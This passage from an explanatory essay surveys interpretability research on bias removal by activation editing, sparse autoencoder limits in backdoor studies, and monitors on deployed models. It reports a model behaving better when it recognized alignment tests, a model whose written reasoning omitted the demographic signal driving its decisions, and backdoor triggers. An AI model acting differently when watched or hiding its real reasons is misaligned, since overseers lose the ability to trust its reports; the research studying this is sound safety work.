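*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on résumés that differed in the applicant's apparent race or gender. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black applicants and women. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

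Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when researchers changed only the demographic signal, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

For four open models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the researchers edited the activations directly. They found a race direction and a gender direction by subtracting group averages, using invented scenarios unrelated to the résumés. They then changed every activation list v at every layer:

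v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, v · u is the score along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. If the groups average 5 and 1, b is 3, and the edit moves every applicant's score to 3. Later layers can then no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups, though they might still do so in some other way.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only sign of race in a résumé was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had used no such examples to build the direction. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The smaller Gemma 3 model lost more than the larger one, but one pair is not enough to establish a trend with size.

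This is the best result so far for a method that works inside the model, because it changed actual decisions with little downside. But even a small gap between groups can matter when an employer is selective. If the model invites 12.5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, the gap is only 2.5 points, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.8, right at the US threshold. The edit also requires access to the activations, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot apply it. Finally, someone has to choose which attributes to edit, and Karvonen and Marks covered two races and two genders, not age, disability or other grounds for discrimination.

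### Partial explanations and practical monitors

Sparse autoencoders leave out part of a model's activity, though they once seemed the most promising route to a full account of it. Replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones can therefore change the model's behavior. Antoun and colleagues counted a test of switching off features only if the backdoor still made the model change language at least half of the time with the rebuilt activations alone. Otherwise, poor reconstruction might have suppressed the backdoor.

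Autoencoders also require more computing resources as models grow. For activation lists of 4,096 numbers, an autoencoder with 65,536 features has about 540 million parameters. A set covering three places in each of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model would have about 52 billion, several times as many as the model itself. Antoun and colleagues also tried to train autoencoders on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, but training did not reliably converge and they lacked the resources for many more attempts.

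Simpler tools often work just as well. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. By that December, the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors work likely to improve safety within 18 months, after a complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult. One reason for the urgency is that newer models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If this continues, models' stated reasons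 will reveal less as models become more capable, and reading their activations will matter more.

There is evidence that interpretability methods can help find problems even when they explain only part of a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehavior in its alignment tests fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

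Some newer tools translate activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the list from the description. Descriptions earn a higher reward when the second model can rebuild the list more accurately. They can include a user's gender or occupation when the model being examined could have inferred it from context, which might help auditors notice bias they had not thought to test for. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so researchers have to confirm important findings by other means.

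Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for some monitors on its deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Such monitors have an advantage over pre-release audits in detecting backdoors because they can read the activations when a user or web page supplies the trigger. They would still have to pick out that one prompt among millions of normal ones.
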